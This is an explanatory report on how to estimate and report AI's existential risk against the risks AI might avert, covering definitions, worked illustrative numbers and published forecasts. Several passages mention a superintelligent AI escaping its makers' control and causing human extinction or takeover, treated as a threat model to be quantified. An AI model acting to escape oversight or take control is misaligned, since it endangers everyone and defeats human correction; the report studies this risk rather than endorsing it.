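# AI as a cause of existential risk and as a protection against it: one net estimate or two

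## The question and the ideas it rests on

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of what it could have become. Researchers who study it usually list nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes. AI is unusual among these because many of the people who regard it as a leading danger also think it could protect humanity against the others. A system far more capable than any human might escape its makers' control and destroy humanity, but it might also design defences against engineered viruses or work out how to deflect an asteroid.

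This double role makes simple statements about AI risk hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher says that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She also thinks that a world without advanced AI would have an 8% chance of one, and that AI, if it arrives and doesn't cause a catastrophe itself, would cut the risk from everything else to 1%. (All three numbers are made up for illustration.) Should she report one net figure that weighs the risk AI adds against the risk it removes, or keep the two separate and combine them only when somebody has a decision to make?

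### Existential catastrophe, advanced AI and P(doom)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the field its basic term, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Another philosopher, Toby Ord, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that both definitions cover dystopias and collapses from which society never recovers, as well as extinction. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

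Whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends more on whether the damage is permanent than on how many people die. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten wouldn't be one if the survivors rebuilt, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be, even if it killed no one. So a person can coherently think AI is much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to cause extinction.

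The same condition complicates any comparison with a world that lacks AI. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of catastrophes includes "technological arrest" and a world government that permanently stops progress. If humanity needs advanced AI to realise most of its potential, then never building it is an existential catastrophe, and the risk of doing without AI is 100% by definition. No estimates would be needed to settle the comparison. It makes more sense to compare the two worlds over a limited period, after which people could still choose to build AI.

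In this report, advanced AI means systems at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The difference matters because the boldest claims about AI ending other dangers apply only to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human values.

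P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI leads to disaster. People often quote a figure without stating their assumptions, so two people who both say "10%" may disagree about nearly all of them. Some mean extinction, while others mean any existential catastrophe. Some count only disasters that AI causes, while others include a nuclear war or a pandemic that AI had no part in. Some assume that somebody builds advanced AI, while others account for the chance that nobody does. Ord's well-known 10% figure for AI covers the twenty-first century, so it combines the chance that someone builds a dangerous system with the chance that the system then causes a catastrophe. It also allows for the serious effort that Ord expects people to put into preventing one, and McAleese thinks the risk would be far higher without that effort.

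These numbers, including the 10% and the 8%, express how likely someone thinks an outcome is, given what they know. They are not measured frequencies, because we have no record of other civilisations building AI from which to count outcomes. Bostrom illustrates this kind of probability with the first atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere in a chain reaction. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but given what was known then, there was a real risk, and people have to make decisions using what they know at the time.

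### Dangers that build up and dangers met once

The 10% and the 8% differ in how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear war is the standard man-made example, because every year that large arsenals exist carries some chance that someone will use them. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, arises once, when humanity passes from one condition to another. The standard example is the first deployment of a superintelligent AI. According to *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), although Nick Beckstead had mentioned it a year earlier.

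Suppose the 8% in the illustration covers a century and consists entirely of state risk at a constant rate. The risk is then a little over 0.08% a year, or about 4% over fifty years, and ending the exposure early avoids the risk from the remaining years. A transition risk has no yearly rate, so waiting ten years to deploy a superintelligence doesn't in itself make the deployment more dangerous. The delay might lower the danger if people use the time to learn how to deploy it safely, or raise it if they use the time to race. The EA Forum entry therefore concludes that a state risk gives some reason to act soon, while a transition risk by itself creates no presumption for or against delay.

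The entry also makes a shakier inference, that most of the danger probably lies in transitions. Its reasoning is that natural risks are typically state risks, while man-made risks, which make up much the larger share of the total, are often transition risks. But nuclear war is man-made, and its risk builds up year by year. A world without AI would also face transitions, such as the arrival of easy synthetic biology or of molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). The 8% baseline therefore mixes both kinds of risk, and treating all of it as risk that builds up steadily each year is an assumption.

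McAleese gives the simplest form of the argument for treating AI as a transition that could end the other dangers. Once a superintelligence exists, either it causes a catastrophe or it doesn't. If it doesn't, because it is aligned, it poses no danger itself and is capable enough to remove the dangers that remain. In both cases the total risk stops rising. *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives a more hopeful version. It includes a friendly superintelligence among its strategies and suggests that such a mind might spot cosmic dangers that humans cannot conceive of.

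Much of this argument depends on what "superintelligence" is taken to include. A system could be able to prevent every engineered pandemic but lack the authority to do it, which might require watching every laboratory on Earth. Routes to safety that don't require superintelligence, such as better vaccines or settlements on other planets, would also lower the 8% without anyone taking the 10% risk.

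The transition may not be a single step either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI well short of human level can already act as a risk factor, Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. For example, an AI arms race between great powers could make war more likely and cooperation on other dangers harder. On their account, AI can raise the state risks for years before any superintelligence exists to lower them. They accept that AI may also help against existential risks, but do not address the net effect. Anyone estimating it has to decide whether to count a nuclear war that an AI race helped to start as a danger of AI or as one of the other dangers.

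### Which technology should come first

Authors asked about AI's two roles well before anyone talked of P(doom). In 2002, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world might end, but he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above it. He expected destructive self-replicating machines to be easier to make than defences against them, so for a time safety would depend on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. To estimate humanity's chances, he wanted to know, among other things, how likely superintelligence was to arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

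Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named both roles in the title of a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and a draft was circulating by 2006. Yudkowsky first warned against overconfidence, writing that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He also stressed that there are few data for quantifying AI risk and that cognitive biases readily distort judgment under such uncertainty. The warning applies equally to AI's protective role, since nobody has data on that either.

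In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the order in which technologies arrive. If humanity develops advanced synthetic biology first, then nanotechnology, then superintelligence, it has to survive the dangers of all three. If superintelligence comes first and that transition goes well, the superintelligence can manage the dangers of the other two, and humanity has run one large risk instead of three. The argument depends on the claim that superintelligence would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

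With the illustrative numbers, building AI earlier is safer. If humanity first faces the 8% baseline danger and then builds AI at an unchanged 10% danger, it gets through both with probability 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%, so the total danger is about 17%. If it builds AI at the start, the total is about 11%, including the small danger that remains from other sources.

That order of preference assumes the 10% stays unchanged, and it reverses if waiting lowers the figure far enough. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a main reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable was that he judged the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. He could therefore consistently want superintelligence to come before nanotechnology and still want it to come late.

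The same notes record a doubt from Kenzi Amodei, who appealed to the Great Filter. This is the idea that some step between lifeless planets and galaxy-spanning civilisations must be extremely improbable, since we see no sign of other civilisations. If that step lies ahead of us, something tends to destroy civilisations at about our stage. A runaway AI is an imperfect candidate, because it might well spread through space and be visible itself. The lack of visible civilisations could therefore be a reason to rate the other dangers higher than Bostrom did. It is a weak reason, though, because Bostrom had already observed in 2002 that what we know of evolution is consistent with the improbable step being behind us.

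### Three meanings of "normalising"

The listener who asks "compared with what?" wants the researcher to normalise her figure, or express it relative to a reference point. She can do this in at least three ways, which give different answers. Here, the 10% is the AI-caused risk, the 8% is the baseline risk, and the 1% is the residual risk.

| Operation | With the illustrative numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
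| Subtract baseline risk from AI-caused risk | 10% − 8% | 2 percentage points |
| Divide AI-caused risk by baseline risk | 10% ÷ 8% | 1.25 |
| Report total risk with AI and without it | 10.9% and 8% | two figures, side by side |

Subtracting the baseline risk from the risk that AI causes a catastrophe shows how much more dangerous AI is than the dangers it might replace. This crude subtraction omits the danger from other sources that remains in a world with AI. In the illustration, there is a 90% chance that AI causes no catastrophe, and in that case a 1% chance that something else does, which adds 0.9 points to AI's 10%. Total risk with AI is therefore 10.9%, which is 2.9 points above the 8% baseline, not the 2 points that the crude subtraction gives. The term "net figure" should refer to total risk with AI minus the baseline, which is positive if building AI raises the overall danger and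 negative if it lowers it.

Dividing one risk by the other shows that AI is 1.25 times as dangerous as the baseline. Doctors and epidemiologists often use ratios like this, which are useful for comparing hazards of very different sizes. But a ratio doesn't show how large the risks are. If both risks were a hundred times smaller, at 0.1% and 0.08%, the ratio would still be 1.25, though the world would be much safer.

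The third operation gives one total for each world instead of a single number, and leaves the listener to compare them. This answers the question "compared with what?", though some people would hesitate to call it normalising. It also shows the level of danger, which neither the difference nor the ratio does. But the first total, 10.9%, still combines the danger from AI with the danger from everything else, without showing how much comes from each.

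### The two positions

One position holds that people should estimate and report AI's net effect on existential risk, because humanity is choosing between a world with advanced AI and a world without it, and what matters is which is safer. On this view, a 10% estimate of the risk AI causes is misleading by itself, just as the death rate of an operation is misleading without the death rate of the untreated disease.

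The other position is that people should estimate and report AI-caused risk and baseline risk separately, because the two rest on different evidence and respond to different actions. On this view, people should combine the estimates only when they face a particular decision, and the right way to combine them depends on that decision.

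## Defining the two probabilities so that they can be compared

Before the researcher can compare her 10%, 8% and 1%, she has to settle which event she means, over what period, and what would happen otherwise. If she settles these points differently for AI and the baseline, the difference between her figures is meaningless. Even if she is consistent, her choices can determine whether AI appears to be a danger or a protection.

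### The event, the period and the alternative

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that even human extinction needs qualifying as a definition. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe. She also argues that, from an impartial standpoint, the replacement of humans by other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe. This second qualification matters much more for AI than for the other dangers, because an AI that displaced humanity might be a successor or might create successors, whereas a virus would leave none. Two people who expect the same events can therefore report different AI-caused risks, depending on whether they count such a replacement as a catastrophe.

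Like Bostrom and Ord, Greaves would also count lasting collapses and dictatorships, and she adds the example of climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support. This wider definition raises both probabilities, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose that most of the AI disasters in the illustration would be lasting dictatorships and only a fifth would be extinctions, compared with half of the other catastrophes. If only extinctions count, AI-caused risk is 2%, baseline risk is 4% and residual risk is 0.5%, so building AI cuts the total from 4% to about 2.5%. If every existential catastrophe counts, the same beliefs imply that building AI raises the total from 8% to 10.9%.

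An estimator must also decide how permanent the damage has to be. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If only strictly permanent losses count, nobody living under it can be sure that a catastrophe has happened. She leans towards counting an event as a catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the future's expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). She suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. An estimator can use either threshold, provided the same standard applies to dictatorships and ruined post-war societies.

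The choice of period can reverse the result even if the underlying rates stay the same. *What is existential security*, a post on the EA Forum, explains that even a very low yearly risk, if it never falls, makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough time. The table below assumes that humanity builds AI at the start and faces the 10% risk once, and that the 8% and 1% risks are per century and accumulate at constant rates.

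| Period | Baseline risk | Total risk with AI | Net figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4.1% | 10.5% | +6.4 points |
| 100 years | 8.0% | 10.9% | +2.9 points |
| 200 years | 15.4% | 11.8% | −3.6 points |
| 1,000 years | 56.6% | 18.6% | −38.0 points |

The sign changes after about 144 years. Bostrom made a similar point informally in his UnHerd interview with Florence Read, when he doubted that civilisation would stay on track if people waited a thousand years to develop AI. But the bottom row should carry little weight, because it assumes that in a thousand years nobody finds another way to make the world safer. The longer the period, the more the answer depends on assumptions like that one. The running illustration uses a century.

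The comparison must also specify what people do instead of building advanced AI now. The 8% assumes that nobody builds it this century. If people would instead build it at the end of the century, the baseline is the 17% worked out earlier, and building AI now lowers the danger by about 6 points. People might also stop at narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at one kind of task, such as designing vaccines. Narrow systems might reduce the baseline to, say, 5%, and going on to advanced AI would then add 5.9 points. Or they might increase it, since Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that systems well below human level can already make other catastrophes more likely. If they raised the baseline to 12%, going on to advanced AI would reduce the danger by 1.1 points.

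"If nobody builds AI" is also ambiguous because asking how bad things look once people learn of an event differs from asking what the event would cause. Greaves illustrates this distinction with a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. If the public discovered this, the discovery would be strong evidence of a catastrophe but wouldn't cause one.

Likewise, anyone who learned that a century had passed without AI would have some reason to suspect that a war had destroyed the chip factories. Suppose AI arrives in year fifty unless a catastrophe or a government ban prevents it. In the illustration, about 4% of histories end in catastrophe before then. If governments ban AI in another 4%, roughly half of the histories without AI contain a catastrophe, but that is no reason to think a ban would be that dangerous. Baseline risk has to be the risk humanity would face if people chose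 not to build AI.

### From three probabilities to two totals

Imagine 1,000 equally likely histories of the coming century in which humanity builds advanced AI at the start. With an AI-caused risk (p) of 10%, AI causes an existential catastrophe in 100 of them. That leaves 900, and with a residual risk (e) of 1%, something else causes a catastrophe in 9 of those. The total is 109 histories out of 1,000, or 10.9%. In symbols:

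total risk with AI = p + (1 − p)e

The factor (1 − p) is there because e applies only to the histories in which AI has not already caused a catastrophe. Now imagine the same 1,000 starting points without AI. With a baseline risk (b) of 8%, 80 of them lead to catastrophe. The net figure is the difference between the two totals:

net figure = p + (1 − p)e − b = 0.10 + 0.009 − 0.08 = 0.029

These are the 2.9 points found earlier. Subtracting b from p gives only 2 points, because it leaves out the 9 histories in which something else goes wrong.

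Even an error of 0.9 points can change whether AI appears to raise or lower total risk. The net figure is zero when p = (b − e)/(1 − e), which in the illustration is 7/99, or about 7.1%. If AI-caused risk were 7.5%, the crude subtraction would give a half-point reduction in total risk, but the total would actually rise from 8% to 8.4%.

The break-even point depends on how well AI protects against other risks. If residual risk were 5% instead of 1%, AI-caused risk would have to be below about 3.2% for AI to reduce the total danger. If residual risk were the full 8%, any AI-caused risk would increase the total.

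### Caused and averted catastrophes

It is natural to describe the net figure as the risk that AI causes minus the risk that it averts. But "caused" and "averted" both compare two possible histories that begin from the same point, one with advanced AI and one without. Only one of the two will ever happen. Each starting point falls into one of four groups:

| | No catastrophe without AI | Catastrophe without AI |
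|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe with AI** | AI causes it | It happens either way |
| **No catastrophe with AI** | Safe either way | AI averts it |

Caused risk in this sense differs from p. Suppose a rogue AI destroys humanity in 2050, but without AI a nuclear war would have done so in 2080. The AI disaster belongs in p because AI brought it about, but it isn't caused risk, because the century would have included a catastrophe even without AI. Caused risk can also include catastrophes that p leaves out. A race to build AI might start a nuclear war that an estimator counts under e, as a catastrophe from another source, even though it wouldn't have happened without AI.

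The two totals don't reveal how many starting points lie in each group. To see why, take the 1,000 starting points again. With AI, 109 of them lead to catastrophe, and without AI, 80 do. Let k be the number that lead to catastrophe either way. Then:

- AI causes a catastrophe in 109 − k cases.
- AI averts a catastrophe in 80 − k cases.
- The difference is 29 cases, whatever k is.

The overlap k must be between 0 and 80, since only 80 cases end in catastrophe without AI. If k is 0, AI causes 109 catastrophes and averts 80, and if k is 80, it causes 29 and averts none. Caused risk can therefore be anywhere from 2.9% to 10.9% and averted risk anywhere from 0% to 8%, but caused risk is always 2.9 points higher. Statisticians call such limits Fréchet bounds. If catastrophes with and without AI were statistically independent, k would be about 9, giving a caused risk of about 10.0% and an averted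 risk of about 7.1%.

Averted risk can be zero even when the risk from other sources falls from 8% to 1%. Suppose the histories in which AI destroys humanity are mostly ones that would have ended badly anyway, perhaps because their governments can't cooperate on any danger. In those histories, AI destroys humanity before a war or a pandemic can. The remaining 900 contain few catastrophes because the most dangerous cases are gone, even if AI protected no one. A low residual risk is therefore weak evidence by itself that AI protects people.

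Knowing the two totals exactly wouldn't determine k. Somebody who could watch a thousand Earths with AI and a thousand without it would learn the 10.9% and the 8%, but not which of the Earths that perished with AI would have perished anyway. Knowing how catastrophes happen can narrow the range of possible values for k. Shared causes, such as governments that can't cooperate, make the overlap larger, while an asteroid impact has nothing to do with how carefully people build AI. Whether a decision requires knowing the sizes of caused and averted risk is a separate question.

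### One catastrophe under several headings

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that ends civilisation. An AI researcher might count this under AI, and a biosecurity researcher might count it under engineered pandemics. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument for counting it under AI, which it calls "catastrophic tools". The argument is that there seem to be non-AI technologies that would endanger humanity, and AI will speed up their development and put them in more hands, so developing AI is an existential risk. The paper also lists replies, including that developing a dangerous technology need not make its use likely, and that technologies deadly enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon. These replies bear on how likely the AI-designed virus is, but they don't settle which category to count it under.

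Whether the virus is counted under AI or biology affects p and e but not the total. Suppose 20 of the 100 AI disasters in the illustration are pandemics of this kind. If the researcher moves them to biology, p falls to 8%. Of the remaining 920 histories, 29 now end in catastrophe from other sources, so e rises to about 3.2%. The total is still 109 in 1,000, or 10.9%. But the crude subtraction of b from p falls from 2 points to zero, and the ratio of p to b falls from 1.25 to 1, even though only the classification has changed. The total is wrong only if she counts the same pandemics under both headings, which would raise it to 12.9%.

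A subtler kind of double counting can affect the baseline. A forecast of pandemic risk for the actual world probably already includes the risk from terrorists who use AI. If the researcher uses that forecast as b, her estimate for a world without AI will include some of the risk that AI creates, and AI will look safer than it is.

Many of these indirect effects make AI what Ord calls a risk factor. *Existential risk factor*, a wiki entry that draws on *The Precipice*, defines the opposite, a security factor, as anything that decreases the probability of an existential catastrophe. AI could be both if it made nuclear war more likely but led to better vaccines.

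Risk factors can't be added up like separate sources of catastrophe. War between great powers is the usual example, and *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) traces three routes from rivalry to catastrophe. Tension can increase other risks before any fighting starts, a war can destroy civilisation directly, or a war can leave the survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster. The paper's numerical model omits the first route because even the direction of its effect was unclear, since tension may also push countries to develop better defences. A nuclear war that grew out of a race to build AI could appear under nuclear weapons, great-power conflict and AI, so adding up the three risks would count the same war three times.

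If we blame a catastrophe on every factor whose absence would have prevented it, the shares of blame can add up to more than 100%. For example, if a particular war requires both an AI race and large nuclear arsenals, removing either one prevents it, so each is responsible for the whole war. This rule works for comparing a world that has AI with one that doesn't, but not for dividing up the blame within one world.

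The difficulty grows if the damage builds up slowly. Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts such events with an "accumulative" path, on which many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and loss of trust in institutions, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. If that shock were a natural pandemic that a healthier society would have survived, an observer who looked only at the last event would classify the collapse as biological. Kasirzadeh defends the path as a plausible causal account but leaves its probability to other work, so her argument can't be used to calculate how much to add to p. It does give the estimator a reason to check whether the 10% estimate covers only sudden takeovers.

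Some catastrophes also prevent others. Actuaries call causes of death that pre-empt one another competing risks. For example, a man who dies of a heart attack at sixty can't die of cancer at seventy. Bostrom described the same effect when he told Read that synthetic biology might destroy humanity before it got to "roll the die with AI". If humanity faces the 8% danger first and then builds AI at a 10% danger, AI destroys it in 10% of the remaining 92% of histories, which is 9.2% overall. The overall figure is below 10% because fewer histories get as far as building AI, not because AI is any safer.

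A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 therefore isn't an estimate of p. Like Ord's 10%, it allows for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI in time, and it is lower still because something else may destroy humanity first. Better protection against pandemics would raise such a forecast, because humanity would be more likely to survive long enough to face AI. Anyone estimating p has to assume that humanity survives to build advanced AI.

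### Too much AI and too little

Under the definitions so far, a catastrophe that happens because nobody built AI belongs to the baseline. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) would classify it as "due to AI", because it counts any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The paper reports the results of a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and then divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all.

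A reader of the post noticed how broad the survey's definition is. Suppose nobody has built human-level AI by 2050, a nuclear war that year destroys humanity's future, and an aligned AI would have prevented it. Under that definition, the war counts as a catastrophe due to AI. One of the authors replied that they had meant to include such cases, but wasn't sure that respondents had understood this and regretted not making it clear in the instructions.

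The next objection in the discussion was that "too much" and "too little" use of AI don't belong in one question, because the two failures call for very different action and nobody could use a combined figure to decide whether to stop AI research or put more money into it. The author replied that humanity could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey was meant to find out which scenarios researchers thought most likely, not what to do about them.

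The reply is a fair defence of the survey, but an estimator can't use the same definition for p. Under that definition, every catastrophe in a world without AI that AI would have averted would count as due to AI. In the illustration, that could be anything up to the full 8%. The same nuclear war would then count both as part of the baseline and as a danger of AI, and AI's protective effect would raise the estimate of its danger.

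One version of the "too little" worry is that never building AI could itself be a catastrophe, even without a war or pandemic. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) uses the term "permanent stagnation" for futures in which humanity survives but never comes close to the limits of what its technology could achieve. He expects a civilisation near those limits to be able to build superintelligent minds, so a world that renounced them forever might well count as stagnant. He told Read that it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI. He had also begun to worry about a stigma strong enough to produce a permanent ban, though he still thought people should be somewhat more concerned about AI's dangers than they were.

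Greaves offers a reason not to count the whole baseline as a catastrophe. She notes that an event, in ordinary usage, is something that happens. Never settling space is the absence of an event, so one might not call it a catastrophe, but might still use the word for an event that made settlement much less likely. By the same reasoning, a century without AI isn't a catastrophe in itself, but an irrevocable treaty against building it might be. Her definition also makes the answer depend on how likely people already were to build beneficial AI. If they were almost certain to build it, losing the chance would be a catastrophe. If they had almost no chance, failing would leave the future much as it was, and success would be what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

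An estimator who shares Bostrom's worry can add it to the baseline. Suppose that, if humanity gets through the century without AI and without a catastrophe, there is a 5% chance that it has locked itself out of AI for good. That adds 5% of 92%, or 4.6 points, and raises the baseline from 8% to 12.6%. The net figure then changes from +2.9 points to −1.7. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence would add nothing, even if she agreed about the chance of a permanent ban. Evidence about pandemics or nuclear war won't settle this disagreement about what a good future requires, so the 4.6 points should be listed separately from the 8%.

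## Estimating each side from the evidence available

The researcher could now try to replace her invented numbers with published ones. She would find dozens of estimates of the danger from AI and a handful of the danger from everything else, but almost nothing on how much danger would remain if AI arrived and went well. She needs that last number to estimate how much protection AI offers.

### What forecasters say about AI

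The most elaborate exercise so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about 170 participants forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then in mixed groups of experts and superforecasters, revising their numbers along the way.

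The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed widely about the total risk, but both thought AI made up a large part of it. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, when people who answered zero are excluded, the geometric mean of the participants' AI forecasts is about 40% of the geometric mean for all causes.

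Neither 3% nor 0.38% is an estimate of p, because both count only extinction and, like Ord's 10%, allow for the possibility that advanced AI isn't developed within the century. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose from about 0.2% to 1%.

A calculation in the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* shows how large this adjustment can be. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways for humanity to survive AI: the science stalls, governments ban it, the systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Somebody who gives each a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail gets a P(doom) of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the first two work by preventing powerful AI from being built. Once it exists, only the last two can help, so the same person should put p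 at 25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 1 in 10,000 overall, but 1 in 100 once powerful AI exists. These percentages are examples and cover a few thousand years, but the adjustment works the same way over a century.

Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction is at least 5%, because a lower figure takes more confidence than people realise. To get the chance down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be at least 75% sure that harmless goals or human oversight would save us if it did.

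AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

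The response rate was about 10%, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method. Of the 1,580 people in the final analysis, 1,489 answered a question about extinction, so respondents didn't skip it for lack of interest, but we don't know what the roughly 90% who didn't reply to the invitation would have said. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

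Some of those people give higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers video interviews with twelve current and former employees of three AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and those with something alarming to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

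Individual figures like these are hard to use even when the speaker is well known. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes an estimate of 10–20% to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 50% to him. Both may accurately reflect what he said, but about different events or under different assumptions. Individual estimates range from 0% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

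A more recent Forecasting Research Institute survey comes closer to p because it specifies how far AI advances. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert puts the chance at 2%. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimate is 10%. This definition includes catastrophes that are not existential, since humanity would probably recover from losing a tenth of its people, but it leaves out a bloodless permanent dictatorship, which would be existential.

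| Who answered | Event | How far AI advances | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Not fixed | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | Not fixed | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | Not fixed | 10% |
| Institute's panel of experts, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Rapidly | 10% |
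| Institute's panel of experts, 2026 | Same | Slowly | 2% |

The two 10% medians in the table agree by accident, as they are about different events and different worlds.

None of these questions specifies how hard people will try to make AI safe, so respondents have to guess. Two who agree about the technology may give different numbers because one expects strict regulation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the previous AI Impacts survey, includes three versions of its question. One names human inability to control AI as the cause and another adds a limit of 100 years, but none mentions safety work. Ord's 10% already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, so lowering it because people will work on the problem would count that effort twice.

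Two surveys do better by specifying how much safety effort they assume. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2020 survey asked a separate question about a world in which AI safety gets no further investment from longtermists and like-minded groups. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same experts also gave estimates that assume practical countermeasures, and the number of risks above 10% fell to five. These catastrophes are not existential, and the 24 figures can't be added up. Still, changing the assumption about countermeasures, which other surveys leave unstated, moved most of the risks across the 10% threshold.

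The questions about AI-caused catastrophes also do not count the catastrophes AI prevents. That is correct for estimating p, but a respondent who expects AI to stop a pandemic can express that belief only in answer to a question about all causes together, where it could not be separated from the respondent's other beliefs about risk.

### The danger without AI

For the other dangers, most discussions start from the estimates that Ord gave in *The Precipice* for the next hundred years.

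| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | about 1 in 30 |
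| Other dangers from human activity | about 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Everything together | about 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI combine to about 8.7% if the dangers are independent. But he rounds heavily, and working backwards from his total of one in six gives about 7.4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes his total as a 16.7% chance of extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points from AI, but Ord's figures aren't limited to extinction.

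None of these totals is exactly b. Ord estimated the dangers of the actual century, in which he thinks somebody may well build advanced AI. His figure for engineered pandemics may therefore include the risk that AI helps terrorists, but it may also allow for AI helping to stop them, and nobody can remove the two effects without knowing how much weight he gave each. He also allowed for serious effort against all the dangers, so a baseline taken from his table already assumes that humanity becomes more careful about pandemics.

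The tournament's superforecasters were much less worried than Ord about engineered diseases. Their median was a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Ord gives a 3.3% chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's whole future, which is a far worse event at four times the probability. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI only 2.1%, yet they thought AI was several times more likely to cause extinction. Measuring the baseline by large death tolls rather than extinction therefore makes AI look less dangerous relative to other risks.

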